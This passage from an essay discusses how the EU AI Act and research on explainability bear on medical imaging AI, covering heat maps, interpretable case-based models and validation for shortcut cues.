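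A competency test works well when it resembles the job. A doctor who passes an exam has also spent years learning anatomy, so examiners can reasonably assume that she won't diagnose pneumonia from a hospital's stamp on the X-ray. They can't assume this about a network, so a competency test for AI would need cases that are unnecessary in a doctor's exam, such as the same X-ray with two different stamps.

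### What the European Union asks for

In the European Union, an imaging product needs a CE mark under the medical device rules. For most diagnostic software, an independent organisation called a notified body has to assess the product first. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies AI devices that need such an assessment as high-risk and adds requirements for them. Manufacturers can combine the paperwork, and the notified body checks the Act's requirements as part of the medical device assessment.

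Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's accuracy, limitations and foreseeable risks. Where applicable, they must also describe any ability the system has to provide information relevant to explaining its output. The article doesn't require a heat map or any other particular method.

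Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it when necessary. The article explicitly mentions automation bias and says that available interpretation tools should be taken into account. A manufacturer could support this oversight with a good manual, training and a display of uncertainty. If it relied on a heat map, evidence that the map made users more likely to accept wrong advice would count against it.

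Article 86 comes closest to a right to explanation. It lets people affected by certain decisions ask the organisation that made the decision to explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. But it applies only to systems in Annex III, a separate list of sensitive uses that leaves out diagnostic devices that are high-risk only because of the medical device rules. The list does include systems for triaging emergency patients, so it could be hard to decide whether some software that prioritises urgent scans is covered.

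Even where Article 86 applies, it concerns the AI system's role in a decision. A hospital might explain that the software flagged a scan and that a radiologist confirmed the finding, without describing the model's internal components, such as attention heads.

The Act as adopted would apply the high-risk requirements to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying this to as late as 2 August 2028. On either timetable, Articles 13 and 14 do not yet bind manufacturers of imaging devices as of December 2026. The medical device rules already apply, including their requirements for clinical evidence and monitoring after sale.

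### The argument over mandatory explanations

Researchers disagree about whether regulators should go further and require explanations. *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argues against relying on current explanation methods. It points out that when a method highlights a region of an image, people tend to assume that the network used whatever they would have looked for there. It recommends thorough validation instead. Doctors similarly use paracetamol because trials show that it works, although its mechanism is only partly understood.

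Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) argued in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* that regulators should not strictly require explanations and should focus on safety and effectiveness, including how people use the device. Many explanation methods build a simple model that imitates a complicated one, then use the simple model to explain the complicated model's outputs. But the simple model can produce the same outputs in a different way.

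In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions*, Rudin (2019) agreed that explanations added afterwards can be unfaithful, but concluded instead that developers should build models that people can understand from the start. Rudin argued that if an explanation matched the original model perfectly, the original would be unnecessary. Rudin also suggested a possible rule against deploying a black-box model for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well.

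This rule avoids the main objection to heat maps, because the explanation is part of the calculation that produces the answer. It also doesn't require patients to accept a less accurate model. But the rule has no effect until somebody builds a good interpretable competitor, and a company selling a black box has little reason to build one. Rudin's milder proposal, that companies report how well interpretable models perform on the same task, would at least let regulators compare the two.

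Imaging is a difficult case because individual pixels have no meaning. Some interpretable networks compare parts of a new image with typical examples and add up the similarities. Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021) applied this approach to breast masses in *A case-based interpretable deep learning model for classification of mass lesions in digital mammography*. Their model bases its prediction on features of the mass's edge that radiologists also use.

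The similarity calculation can still be opaque. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) found in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that two images could look alike to a person but not be scored as similar by such a network. Even compressing an image file could change the result. A network that matches a mass to a known cancer might therefore be responding to effects of the scanner rather than to the mass. The interpretable design makes this easier to investigate, but the network still needs to be tested for it.

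The reader experiments since 2021 mostly strengthen the case against mandatory heat maps. If a rule required one with every prediction, developers could easily satisfy it with maps that looked convincing but didn't help doctors catch errors. However, validation can also miss a fault when nobody has labelled the right subgroup, as happened with the drains, and its advocates sometimes underestimate this weakness.

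Requiring companies to search for shortcuts and report what they tested would be more useful. They could choose candidates by reviewing errors, clustering activations, reading SAE features or asking radiologists. They would then have to edit the suspected cue or measure performance with and without it. This would reward explanations that lead to a testable fault without requiring any others.

No public decision in the United States or Europe is known to have depended on an explanation of an imaging model's internal workings. AZmed's submission used internal feature maps to draw a contour, but the company based its case for clearance on the product's intended use, similarity to existing devices and performance. The public record is incomplete, however, because the FDA publishes summaries of the devices it clears through the 510(k) route but not of those it refuses, and companies can withdraw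 an application or change a product during review. Outsiders would probably not know if a heat map had led a reviewer to ask for another test.
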